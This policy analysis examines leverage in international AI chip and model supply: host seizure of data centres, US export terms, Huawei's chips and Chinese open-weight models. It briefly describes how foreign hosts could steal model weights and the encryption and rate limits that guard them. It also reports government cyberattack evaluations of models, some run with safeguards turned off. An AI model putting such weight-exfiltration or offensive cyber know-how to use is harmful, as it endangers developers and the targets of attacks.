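A seized oil field can produce for decades, whereas seized chips lose value with each new generation. There is no agreed figure for this loss, so this example assumes that the relative value of output falls by 35 per cent a year for a data centre and 5 per cent a year for an oil field. Both start at 100 in the first year after the seizure.

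| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | All future years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 100 | 65 | 42 | 27 | 18 | 286 |
| Oil field | 100 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 81 | 2,000 |

The oil field yields twenty times its first year's output, while the data centre yields less than three times its own. If another 10 per cent of the machines fail each year for lack of spare parts, the data centre's total drops to 241.

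That could still tempt a government. Suppose the host is entitled to a fifth of the site's computing, the share reportedly meant for G42 in the UAE, and the owner keeps the chips up to date. The host would receive 20 a year, so it would need about 12 years of cooperation to match the 241 it could seize. But the Abu Dhabi campus is supposed to grow from 1 gigawatt to 5. A fifth of the finished campus equals the whole of the first gigawatt, so the host would then receive 241 in about two and a half years.

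The campus's expected growth restrains the host more than the ageing of its chips does. If Washington stopped licensing new chips for the campus, the host would lose much of its reason to leave the existing ones alone. Moscow similarly lost its access to Egyptian ports after it stopped supplying arms. A Gulf government would still have other reasons for restraint, including the risk of losing its own chip supply and American military protection.

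Mexico's expropriation of nearly all foreign oil companies in March 1938 suggests how data-centre owners might respond. The companies organised an embargo, Mexico's oil exports fell by half, and Nazi Germany became its main customer, according to the U.S. State Department's *Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938*. Several American firms settled for about $29 million in 1942, and the British got $130 million in 1947. *The Empire Struck Back*, a study of the episode, argues that this was more than the assets were worth and that American sanctions helped to get it. It also argues that the American companies had been willing to risk expropriation because their fields were in decline. An owner of four-year-old chips would similarly have little to lose, and could refuse the host's demands despite a threat of seizure.

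### Pressure short of seizure

Chips lose value quickly, which makes them less rewarding to seize but makes delays more costly for their owner. The chips in a one-gigawatt site would cost about $25 billion, and at the assumed rate of depreciation they lose some $24 million of value a day, whether or not they are running. A host that cut the power would forgo about $1.2 million a day in electricity revenue, at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. It could claim that the grid was short of power, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

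Withholding a permit is gentler. The owner loses little if the chips haven't arrived, since it can send them to another site, though it may need a new American licence to do so. If the chips are already waiting in crates beside a half-finished building, the owner loses a lot. A host therefore has the most to gain from a dispute just after a large delivery, and the owner can limit the damage by sending chips in small batches.

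Taxing data centres is a slower and more visible form of leverage. According to Eden and colleagues, when Canada introduced its National Energy Program in 1980, foreign oil companies moved rigs out of the country, cancelled new investments and enlisted the US government, which helped them defeat the policy. Data-centre owners could respond in much the same way, by keeping the existing building running and putting the next one elsewhere.

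The host could also demand to see what the data centre's computers are doing. Whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it, which Jesse Marks, a consultant who spoke to EnterpriseAM, calls the "panopticon effect". Encryption protects data fairly well in storage and in transit, but data is harder to protect while a chip is processing it, especially from somebody who can open the server. Such a demand, made secretly, might be more useful to a security service than any tax, and customers might never learn of it.

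### What model weights would add

A host government that seized a data centre would gain much more if it also got a frontier model's weights. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Someone could also copy the weights without seizing the building or leaving obvious signs of the theft.

Developers that serve customers from a foreign site can't fully avoid the risk that their model's weights are seized or stolen, because the chips there need the weights to answer questions. They can keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to chips that prove they are running approved software. If developers hold the keys at home, they can refuse to release them after a seizure, leaving the host with files it can't read. They can also limit how fast data leaves the building. At one megabit a second, a terabyte takes about three months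 to send, which is long enough for somebody to notice. Encryption matters more, because a limit on transfer speed doesn't stop someone from carrying out the drives.

None of these measures is certain to hold against the government that controls the site, which has more time and better access than a foreign hacker. A 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security for model weights and concluded that companies probably couldn't yet reach the highest, which is meant to withstand the most determined operations by the most capable states.

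Washington has also relied on conditions, such as those attached to Qatar's chips. The Biden administration's scheme for trusted data centres, now withdrawn, used the security controls that American agencies require for sensitive cloud data. The surest protection is to keep the newest weights at home and serve older or smaller models from abroad, but a host that wanted to be at the frontier would notice that it didn't have the newest models.

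### The strikes on Amazon's sites

Host governments were responsible for the physical security of the data centres, but in March 2026 the UAE and Bahrain could not protect theirs. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE, and another landed close to one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards justified the Bahrain attack by saying the site had helped American military intelligence, EnterpriseAM reports.

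AWS divides each region into "availability zones" so that customers can keep operating if one fails. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data and resources held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE's three zones. In a notice quoted in Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, it said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Most customers had already moved elsewhere, as AWS had recommended since March.

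Amazon lost expensive equipment, but it could quickly offer its customers space in other countries, so no Gulf government had leverage over its business. A state that runs its own data centre has no comparable fallback. Marks suggests a "digital embassy", in which a government keeps servers abroad under its own law. Estonia has kept copies of core databases in Luxembourg since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter the site without Estonia's approval. No Gulf state has a digital embassy yet.

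The strikes have probably weakened the Gulf hosts' leverage. Reuters reports that the UAE is revising its plans for a major AI campus and may disperse the facilities or put them underground. Either would raise the cost. *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, a Tom's Hardware article citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi complex but had signed no lease by September. The war may not be the only reason. Still, a tenant that hasn't signed can choose another country, which is the position Vernon described investors holding before they invest.

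### The threatened tax

The supplier government can also decide that its companies shouldn't build abroad. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas, because otherwise "China will take all of them". He gave no rate or date, and admitted that he hadn't yet told his officials (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). His one example was Google's plan to spend $15 billion on three data centres in Finland, a NATO member (Information Age, *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat*).

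Foreign governments have good reason to wait and see whether Trump imposes such a tax. It is unclear whether he could. The Constitution gives taxing power to Congress, and Trump didn't name the authority he would use, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban US Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Three days after his remarks, the Commerce Department announced the approval for Qatar, most of it for American-owned data centres.

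The threat nevertheless reduces what a host can expect from American investors. In Australia, which wants such investment, the head of the Australian Computer Society said that if one press conference could cast doubt on the country's AI plans, "we don't have sovereignty. We have a lease." Some Gulf companies saw an opportunity. The head of a Saudi cooling firm told The National, in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, that restrictions on American competitors would be "fantastic news", though he didn't expect them to go so far. A tax would also give hosts more reason to buy the chips themselves, which would leave Washington with less control over the sites than it has when Microsoft runs them.

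### Building abroad or at home

The best argument for building abroad is that power, land and money are available there sooner. American voters favoured limits on data centres in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures decided by 20 November, according to IBTimes UK. The Gulf states have cheap energy, can approve a site without a local vote, and have funds that will help to pay for it. Foreign sites also give faster service to nearby customers and meet local rules on where data must stay. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, says that keeping all the infrastructure in the United States would itself be a vulnerability, and Amazon's customers in Bahrain did benefit from having data centres elsewhere.

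People who want computing kept in the United States can point to the same war and to the need to protect model weights. There, no foreign government can cut the power or send in soldiers, and American courts and police protect the site. The argument about China is weaker than Trump suggested. Chinese companies have rented American chips in overseas data centres, so TechRadar's *We're going to keep it all in this country* argues that bringing the data centres home could strengthen the export bans. But the November rule on remote access doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese customer could rent chips there too unless Washington stopped it.

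How much leverage a host gets depends mostly on how much of a company's computing it has. Amazon could lose its data centres in Bahrain and keep operating. A developer that trained its best models in Abu Dhabi, with no spare capacity elsewhere, would have to take Sheikh Tahnoon's demands seriously. The Biden administration's diffusion rule tried to prevent that kind of dependence. American cloud companies that wanted its broadest permission had to keep at least half of their advanced computing in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the first tier. Those limits ended with the rule, and nothing has replaced them.

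## Can buyers turn to other suppliers or build their own AI?

A buyer that can go elsewhere has less to fear from its supplier. In AI, it could use other chips, use other models or train its own. How much each option helps depends on whether the buyer wants to avoid relying on a particular company or on the US government. A buyer unhappy with Nvidia's prices can go to AMD, as Saudi Arabia's Humain partly has, but AMD needs the same US export licences. A buyer that wants to avoid US control needs a supplier outside it, which for advanced chips means a Chinese one.

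### Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are the strongest Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the US export rules, allows a rough comparison.

| Chip | Release | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | About 54,000 | 8 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 TB/s |
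| Nvidia R200 | Late 2026 | About 140,000 | 19.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 16,000 | 9.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | 56,000 | 14.4 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 112,000 | 38.4 TB/s |

The Huawei numbers come from specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, and the last three chips are still planned. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, it will match the H200 in early 2027 and the B300 in 2028, which puts it roughly three years behind. Its planned chips do better on memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can answer users' questions. Tom's Hardware shows a wider gap in computing power because it credits the H200 with twice the operations that BIS counts, apparently using a rating that assumes the chip can skip many of the calculations.

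Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links up to 15,488 Ascend 960s, compared with 72 chips in an Nvidia rack. These systems use far more electricity for the same work, which would matter less to a Gulf state with cheap gas than to a European state.

Supply is a bigger obstacle for foreign buyers than quality. In September 2026 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China" and that the company had no plan for full-scale expansion abroad. It sends limited volumes to a few countries he did not name. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026, with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 6 billion, equal to about 111,000 Nvidia B300s. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target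 threatens Nvidia’s market dominance* relayed an earlier plan for 600,000 of the older 910C, which has a TPP of roughly 12,000. Even if Huawei met both targets, its output would equal about 244,000 B300s, less than half of the 500,000 chips a year that Washington reportedly planned to approve for the UAE alone.

A buyer can still use Huawei as a threat if it needs only a small number of chips. In September 2026 Malaysia was seriously considering Huawei's 910C chip for a government AI project worth about $494 million, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. If it chose the 910C, Malaysia would be the first government known to have officially preferred Chinese AI chips to American ones. Huawei was also bidding to build a data centre for the Egyptian government, which led the Trump administration to prepare a counterbid even though Egypt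 had bought nothing from Huawei.

Washington still has some leverage over governments that buy from Huawei. In 2025 American officials warned that using Huawei's 910C chip anywhere could violate US export rules. A government that bought it would also risk losing access to Nvidia chips, and most governments want far more chips than Huawei can supply.

### China turns down Nvidia

China has the best alternative of any buyer, and it has refused chips that Washington was willing to sell. In 2024 Nvidia reportedly sold China about a million H20s, a weakened chip designed for that market. Washington stopped the sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. By then Beijing had begun pushing Chinese companies towards domestic chips, partly because the ban had alarmed it, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about security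 risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it.

In December 2025 President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the total processing performance of the H20. The United States eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports of the H200 too. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without giving a reason. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University said that China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

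Beijing's refusal may have helped China get a better offer. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helped their Chinese competitors, and Huawei's growth made that argument more convincing. However, Washington approved the H200 a few weeks after a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths, so the refusal may not have been the main reason. Refusing the H20 and H200 also did not get China Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Nvidia had asked for permission to sell it there, but Trump never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

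China's clearest gain was a protected market for its own chipmakers. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. The Chinese developer DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud offered the model within hours of its release. Huang said in the spring that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Xu believes Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, but Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* notes that Huawei offered no data to support this. China also became harder to threaten, because Washington has little to gain from withholding chips that Beijing won't let in.

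China gave up a great deal of computing power by refusing the H200. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have a combined TPP of 9.5 billion, more than one and a half times that of all the 950PR chips Huawei planned to make in the year. The 950PR's price also rose by about 20 per cent as demand grew. Beijing could accept this partly because Chinese companies could still rent better Nvidia chips in other countries. The remote-access rule of November 2026 restricts that, so refusing the H200 should hurt China more than it did before.

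Few other states could reject Nvidia as China did. China had a domestic chipmaker to protect, enough customers to keep it busy, and the power to order its companies to do without chips they wanted. If Malaysia rejected Nvidia, no Malaysian chipmaker would benefit.

### Chinese models and the closed frontier

Models are easier to replace than chips, because several Chinese companies publish the weights of their best ones. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and American and British government testers measured how well it could carry out cyberattacks (CAISI 2026). In one test, models had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. It scored 32 per cent overall, compared with 24 per cent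 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so foreign customers would not get the same performance from the public versions. The network had no active defenders. Kimi K3's overall rating is based only on the browser test.

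UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The Chinese models were also cheaper. One long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

These results cover cyber tasks only, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. But Washington restricted two models in June 2026 because of their cyber abilities, so foreign governments would notice this gap if Washington did so again. A ministry that mainly translates documents could probably switch to a Chinese model with little trouble. A cyber defence agency would lose more, since its attackers might still have the better models.

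### Stored weights and future releases

Nobody can take back weights that a buyer has downloaded, but a government that rents the same open model from a cloud provider can still lose its account. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep copies of the weights and own enough computers to run them.

Those computers need not be very expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each fit in the memory of about ten B300 chips, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for the model to run well. At $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, 64 chips cost $3.2 million. A government would need many such systems if all its officials used the model every day. Most governments would also run it on American chips, so storing the weights protects a buyer from losing access to the model but not to new hardware.

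A stored model also falls further behind over time. Suppose a buyer's best open model is five months behind the closed frontier. The buyer can keep the gap at about five months as long as Chinese companies keep releasing new open models. If the releases stop, the buyer will be 17 months behind after a year.

Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing the weights of their models. Woodward and Rogoyski mention one possible reason, which is that somebody might use the models to attack Chinese interests. A company might also decide that it could earn more by keeping its best model closed. Moonshot already attaches a custom licence to Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

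Washington could also interfere. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, 179 technology founders and companies wrote to the administration in protest. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were making the opposite case to officials that week. American restrictions could not erase copies that a foreign government already held, but they could make new ones harder to obtain, for example if American cloud companies had to stop offering the models.

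### What national programmes have trained

A state that trains its own model doesn't have to worry about other countries' releases. The training runs with known costs were surprisingly cheap:

- **France.** In 2022 an international group of researchers used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. It took 384 Nvidia chips less than four months, and the computing grant was worth about €3 million.
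- **The UAE.** An Abu Dhabi institute trained Falcon 180B in 2023 with about seven million chip-hours, on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips that it rented from Amazon. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $14 million.
- **India.** The government has set aside about $1.14 billion for the IndiaAI Mission, which pays for computing and supports developers such as Sarvam AI (Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*). Sarvam built one of its 2025 models by training an open-weight model from the French company Mistral further.

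None of these models was at the frontier. Mistral, France's leading developer, is a private company that does not publish its training costs, so its models are hard to compare with the public projects.

Most governments can't build frontier AI themselves. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Britain's main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts. But better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching the performance of a 2023 training run that cost $70 million would cost about $3 million in 2026, even without better chips.

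Almost any determined state can train a model that would have been impressive a few years ago. Doing so adds little leverage while the state can download a better Chinese model for free. The stronger reasons to build a national model are to serve languages that foreign companies neglect and to train staff who could adapt whatever models remained available if a foreign supplier cut off access.

Much of the spending doesn't reduce dependence on the United States. The Center for a New American Security found that about 70 per cent of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The UAE has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips.

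Singh and Sengupta built a planning model of how a government should divide its AI budget among data, computing, models and the fit with local languages and values. In it, a country's control over AI models rises with spending on them, with diminishing returns, and with the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for data and one for computing. A country with 0.8 for data and 0.2 for computing has a product of 0.16, while one with 0.5 for each has 0.25, so raising the lower score helps more. For India, they recommend investing in data and computing together. The model is less useful for judging leverage because it treats the harm from depending on foreign suppliers as fixed. In a real dispute, that harm depends on what the supplier does, and a supplier has less reason to threaten a buyer with a good fallback.

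### Friendly suppliers and joint purchases

Some states spread their risks among friendly countries, much as air forces split arms orders. In February 2025 France and the UAE announced plans to invest €30 billion to €50 billion in a 1-gigawatt AI campus in France. If it is built, it will probably use American chips, so the UAE would still depend on the US government, but the location could make that government's permission easier to get. France is not among the roughly 45 countries where every buyer of advanced chips needs a licence, and the UAE is not in Country Group D:5, whose companies need one everywhere. An Emirati owner could therefore apparently import chips into France without a licence, unless BIS told Nvidia to stop that sale.

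The campus would also be far from Iranian drones, and would strengthen Emirati ties with France, which has Europe's best-known model developer. France would gain a large investor but would host computing power that a foreign state partly controlled. The UAE could slow its spending if the two governments fell out.

Smaller states can pool their money. Through EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating countries, governments buy supercomputers together and share time on them. The EU also wants to support four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, compared with about 550,000 in Elon Musk's Colossus 2.

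Joint purchasing gets each member more computing power, but it may not get better terms. It can if the seller would struggle to replace all the members at once. Suppose ten states each want to buy chips, and each deal is worth 10 in total to the state and the seller. Each state's alternative is worth 2. If one state walks away, the seller can sell its chips elsewhere for 7. If the two sides split the gain over their alternatives equally, the state gets 2.5. If all ten walk away together, the seller may struggle to find enough other customers and get only 4 for each lot, which raises each state's share to 4.

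This works only if the group's orders are large compared with those of other customers waiting to buy. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the backlog of orders was so long that the rule would not affect total revenue. A company that expects to replace that much business would lose little if a group of small governments stopped buying.

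### Which layers change the bargain

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that states without a frontier developer should give up on building one. They recommend several layers of protection instead, some of which would help more in a negotiation than others.

| Layer | Rough cost | During a cut-off | In a negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access guarantees from the supplier government | Whatever that government asks for | Warning and consultation, if it keeps its word | Strong only if breaking the promise is costly |
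| Computers at home to run models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Essential services keep working | More time before the buyer has to concede |
| Stored open weights | Free, apart from the computers | An older model remains | Useful while new models keep appearing |
| Pooled regional capacity | Shared among members | More computing than one state could afford | Small, unless members also negotiate together |
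| Skilled staff and testing | Tens of millions of dollars a year | A faster switch to another model | The threat to switch is easier to believe |

Running models domestically and storing open weights mainly reduce the harm a country suffers before it can adjust to a cutoff, which Keohane and Nye called sensitivity. A hospital, for example, could switch to another model within days. These measures do less to reduce vulnerability, the harm that remains after the country adjusts, because the replacement model may not handle the hardest work and the hospital will eventually need new chips. A supplier government could still win a long dispute, but it would have to keep up the pressure for longer while its own companies lost sales.

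To make sure the fallback works when the buyer needs it, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regularly practicing the switch and having contracts with at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs national-security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

A state can also become less dependent on foreign suppliers by reducing its need for frontier AI. The autonomous cyberattacks seen so far have exploited ordinary weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a poor state gets more security today from fixing these than from training a model. For the same reason, it would lose less if Washington withdrew an advanced model for cyber defence.

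Access guarantees act on the supplier government but don't improve the buyer's alternatives. A government that can cancel a guarantee without losing anything will keep it only while it wants to. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that buyers use their other strengths when negotiating, and mention ASML, the Dutch company that leads the world in machines for making advanced chips. The Taiwanese factories that produce Nvidia's chips depend on those machines, so the Dutch government can withhold something Washington needs. Withholding the machines would eventually reduce Europe's own chip supply, and nobody would expect the Dutch to do it over the loss of one model. The dependence is more useful as a reason for Washington to consult the Netherlands before restricting access, and other EU members could benefit too if they negotiated together.

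## What terms should a selling government set?

The Netherlands can ask Washington to consult it before restricting AI, but Washington decides whether to agree and what to ask for in return. American officials, senators and researchers disagree about those terms. They argue mostly about chips, since no standing US export control now covers model weights.

### Four answers

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in July 2025, "We want the entire world to be running on an American artificial intelligence stack," as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A country that builds its public services on American chips trains its engineers to use them, and later finds it expensive to switch. Its payments help fund the next generation of chips instead of going to Huawei. Selling to a country also lets Washington threaten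 to cut off its supply later.

In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act. It would have required chipmakers seeking export licences to certify that they had offered the chips to American buyers first and had no backlog of American orders, according to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*. Supporters argued that a chip sold abroad can't speed up research at home. The Biden administration's diffusion rule went further, trying to keep the largest computing clusters in the United States and among close allies. The best reason to keep them there is that Washington would then mostly sell access, which it can end quickly, rather than hardware, which it can't take back.

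AI clusters built at home need electricity and public consent. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from that month in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

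Selling in stages is a compromise between these two. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026), a paper for the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, proposes that each year's chip exports to the UAE depend on its compliance so far. The UAE would report on the chips it already had before receiving more, and officials would judge its record by how often chips were diverted and when. A government that sells this way learns how well the buyer complies before sending more chips, and still has later shipments to withhold.

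The fourth answer is to keep money and favours out of licensing. CSET comes closest to this when it warns about Nvidia and AMD's agreement to pay 15 per cent of revenue for licences to sell to China. It calls the arrangement "pay-to-export" and argues that such deals dilute American leverage and normalise transfers of advanced technology with little oversight. The argument applies to investment pledges too. If a pledge can win a licence, a rich state with weak security may get chips before a careful state with less to invest, and officials who have announced a trillion-dollar promise will be reluctant to find fault with the country that made it.

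Private interests are a further reason for a rule against taking investment in return for licences. Warren has demanded answers about the Trump family's business with Abu Dhabi. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. The rule would not stop corruption, but it would remove the easiest way to disguise it.

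Supporters of staged sales disagree about how much foreign investment should matter. Hussain wants Washington to limit its restrictions on the UAE partly because American data centres need Emirati finance. CSET also supports the Gulf deals, but mainly as a way to build security and oversight into other countries' AI systems.

### What the disagreement turns on

The case for selling quickly is strongest if Chinese companies don't yet have many chips to export but soon will. If they already had them, buyers could switch suppliers at any time, and if they won't have them for ten years, Washington can set strict terms. CSET warned in 2025 that the time to establish partnerships might be running out. Huawei still can't meet demand in China, so the warning looks early, but it may still prove right.

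Kratsios's case also depends on customers staying, although they can leave whenever their chips need replacing. Judging by the record of arms sales, even lasting dependence may bring little political obedience. Selling widely may therefore work better for keeping Huawei out of a country than for influencing its government.

Security terms have become easier to verify, at least those on where a chip is located. A server in a known place can send a chip a request and time its reply, which the chip signs in a way no other chip can. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Abu Dhabi within four milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away by cable, because the signal travels both ways. A reply from Shanghai, about 6,400 kilometres away, would take at least 64 milliseconds.

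Nvidia and other companies had said that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use software that can track the chips' location for government audits (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to a Senate committee about export controls.

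Timing a chip's reply doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company renting chips in Abu Dhabi would pass the test, so officials also need customer records, which are easier to falsify. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Hussain would rely partly on the UAE's own export-control system to save Washington the cost of checking, but that would leave the Emirati government reporting on companies it controls.

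The hardest thing to predict is whether a president would stop supply. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. Tencent was to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. No chips had shipped by then.

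President Trump has also intervened on Nvidia's behalf. Huang resigned on 12 November during a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. American officials suspected the former executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Eleven days later, after Trump had pressed the board, Nvidia reinstated Huang. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List the same day, and Trump had ordered a crackdown on smuggling that Lutnick reportedly opposed, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*. So the administration will punish a suspected smuggler, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than cutting off a government that hosts American troops.

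An example shows how these doubts combine. Suppose a supplier government delivers chips in ten shipments, each worth 10 to the buyer, and the buyer can gain 25 once by secretly passing chips to someone else. If the supplier finds out and acts, the remaining shipments stop.

| Chance that diversion stops the shipments | Expected loss after 3 shipments | Expected loss after 6 | Expected loss after 8 | Diversion starts to pay after shipment |
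|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| 50% | 35 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 25% | 17.5 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

If inspectors catch half of all diversions and the president acts on half of those, the chance that a diversion is punished is 25 per cent, and the buyer has reason to cheat from the first shipment. Even perfect tracking would raise that chance only to 50 per cent if the president still acted on half the cases. Staged sales also give the supplier government the least leverage near the end, when few shipments remain to withhold, unless the buyer expects another contract. Nvidia's yearly releases help with this because there is nearly always a better chip for the buyer to hope for.

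### What arms sales have that chip sales lack

The Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify Congress of large arms sales, usually 30 days in advance, or 15 days for NATO members and a few other allies. Congress can block a sale by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way. Committee leaders have more influence before the formal notice. By custom, the State Department shows them a proposed sale first and usually waits if one of them objects, which is how members of Congress held up Turkey's F-16s.

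Buyers of American weapons must also get Washington's consent before passing them on. Denmark and the Netherlands needed it in 2023 to give Ukraine their F-16s. For the most sensitive items, such as Stinger missiles and night-vision devices, the Defense Department requires inventories by serial number, but in January 2024 its inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for more than $1 billion of such equipment sent to Ukraine. The inspector general did not examine whether any of it had been diverted.

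| | Arms | AI chips | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to Congress | Required for large sales | None for individual licences | None |
| Checks after the sale | Inspections, with serial-number counts for some items | BIS checks, plus records kept by exporters and data centres | The developer can monitor accounts |
| Passing it on | Needs American consent | Often needs a licence, as does renting out large amounts to Chinese companies | Mostly a matter for the developer's terms |

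Arms notifications are public and usually list the quantity and an estimated price. Export law generally keeps chip licences confidential, so Mast's release in November came months after the approvals. Even if Congress could never block a chip sale, prompt notice would let members object while officials could still change the terms. The administration would lose some speed and privacy, and foreign competitors would be able to see Nvidia's orders.

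### The bills after the elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. The outgoing Congress may act before then. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that by 4 December the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committees had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet voted on this one.

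| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China and limit Chinese companies' remote access | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Agreed for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, then apply American controls to their companies | Agreed for the defence bill |
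| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license remote use of controlled equipment | Passed by the House in January; not law by 22 November |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information produces | Passed by the Senate in May |
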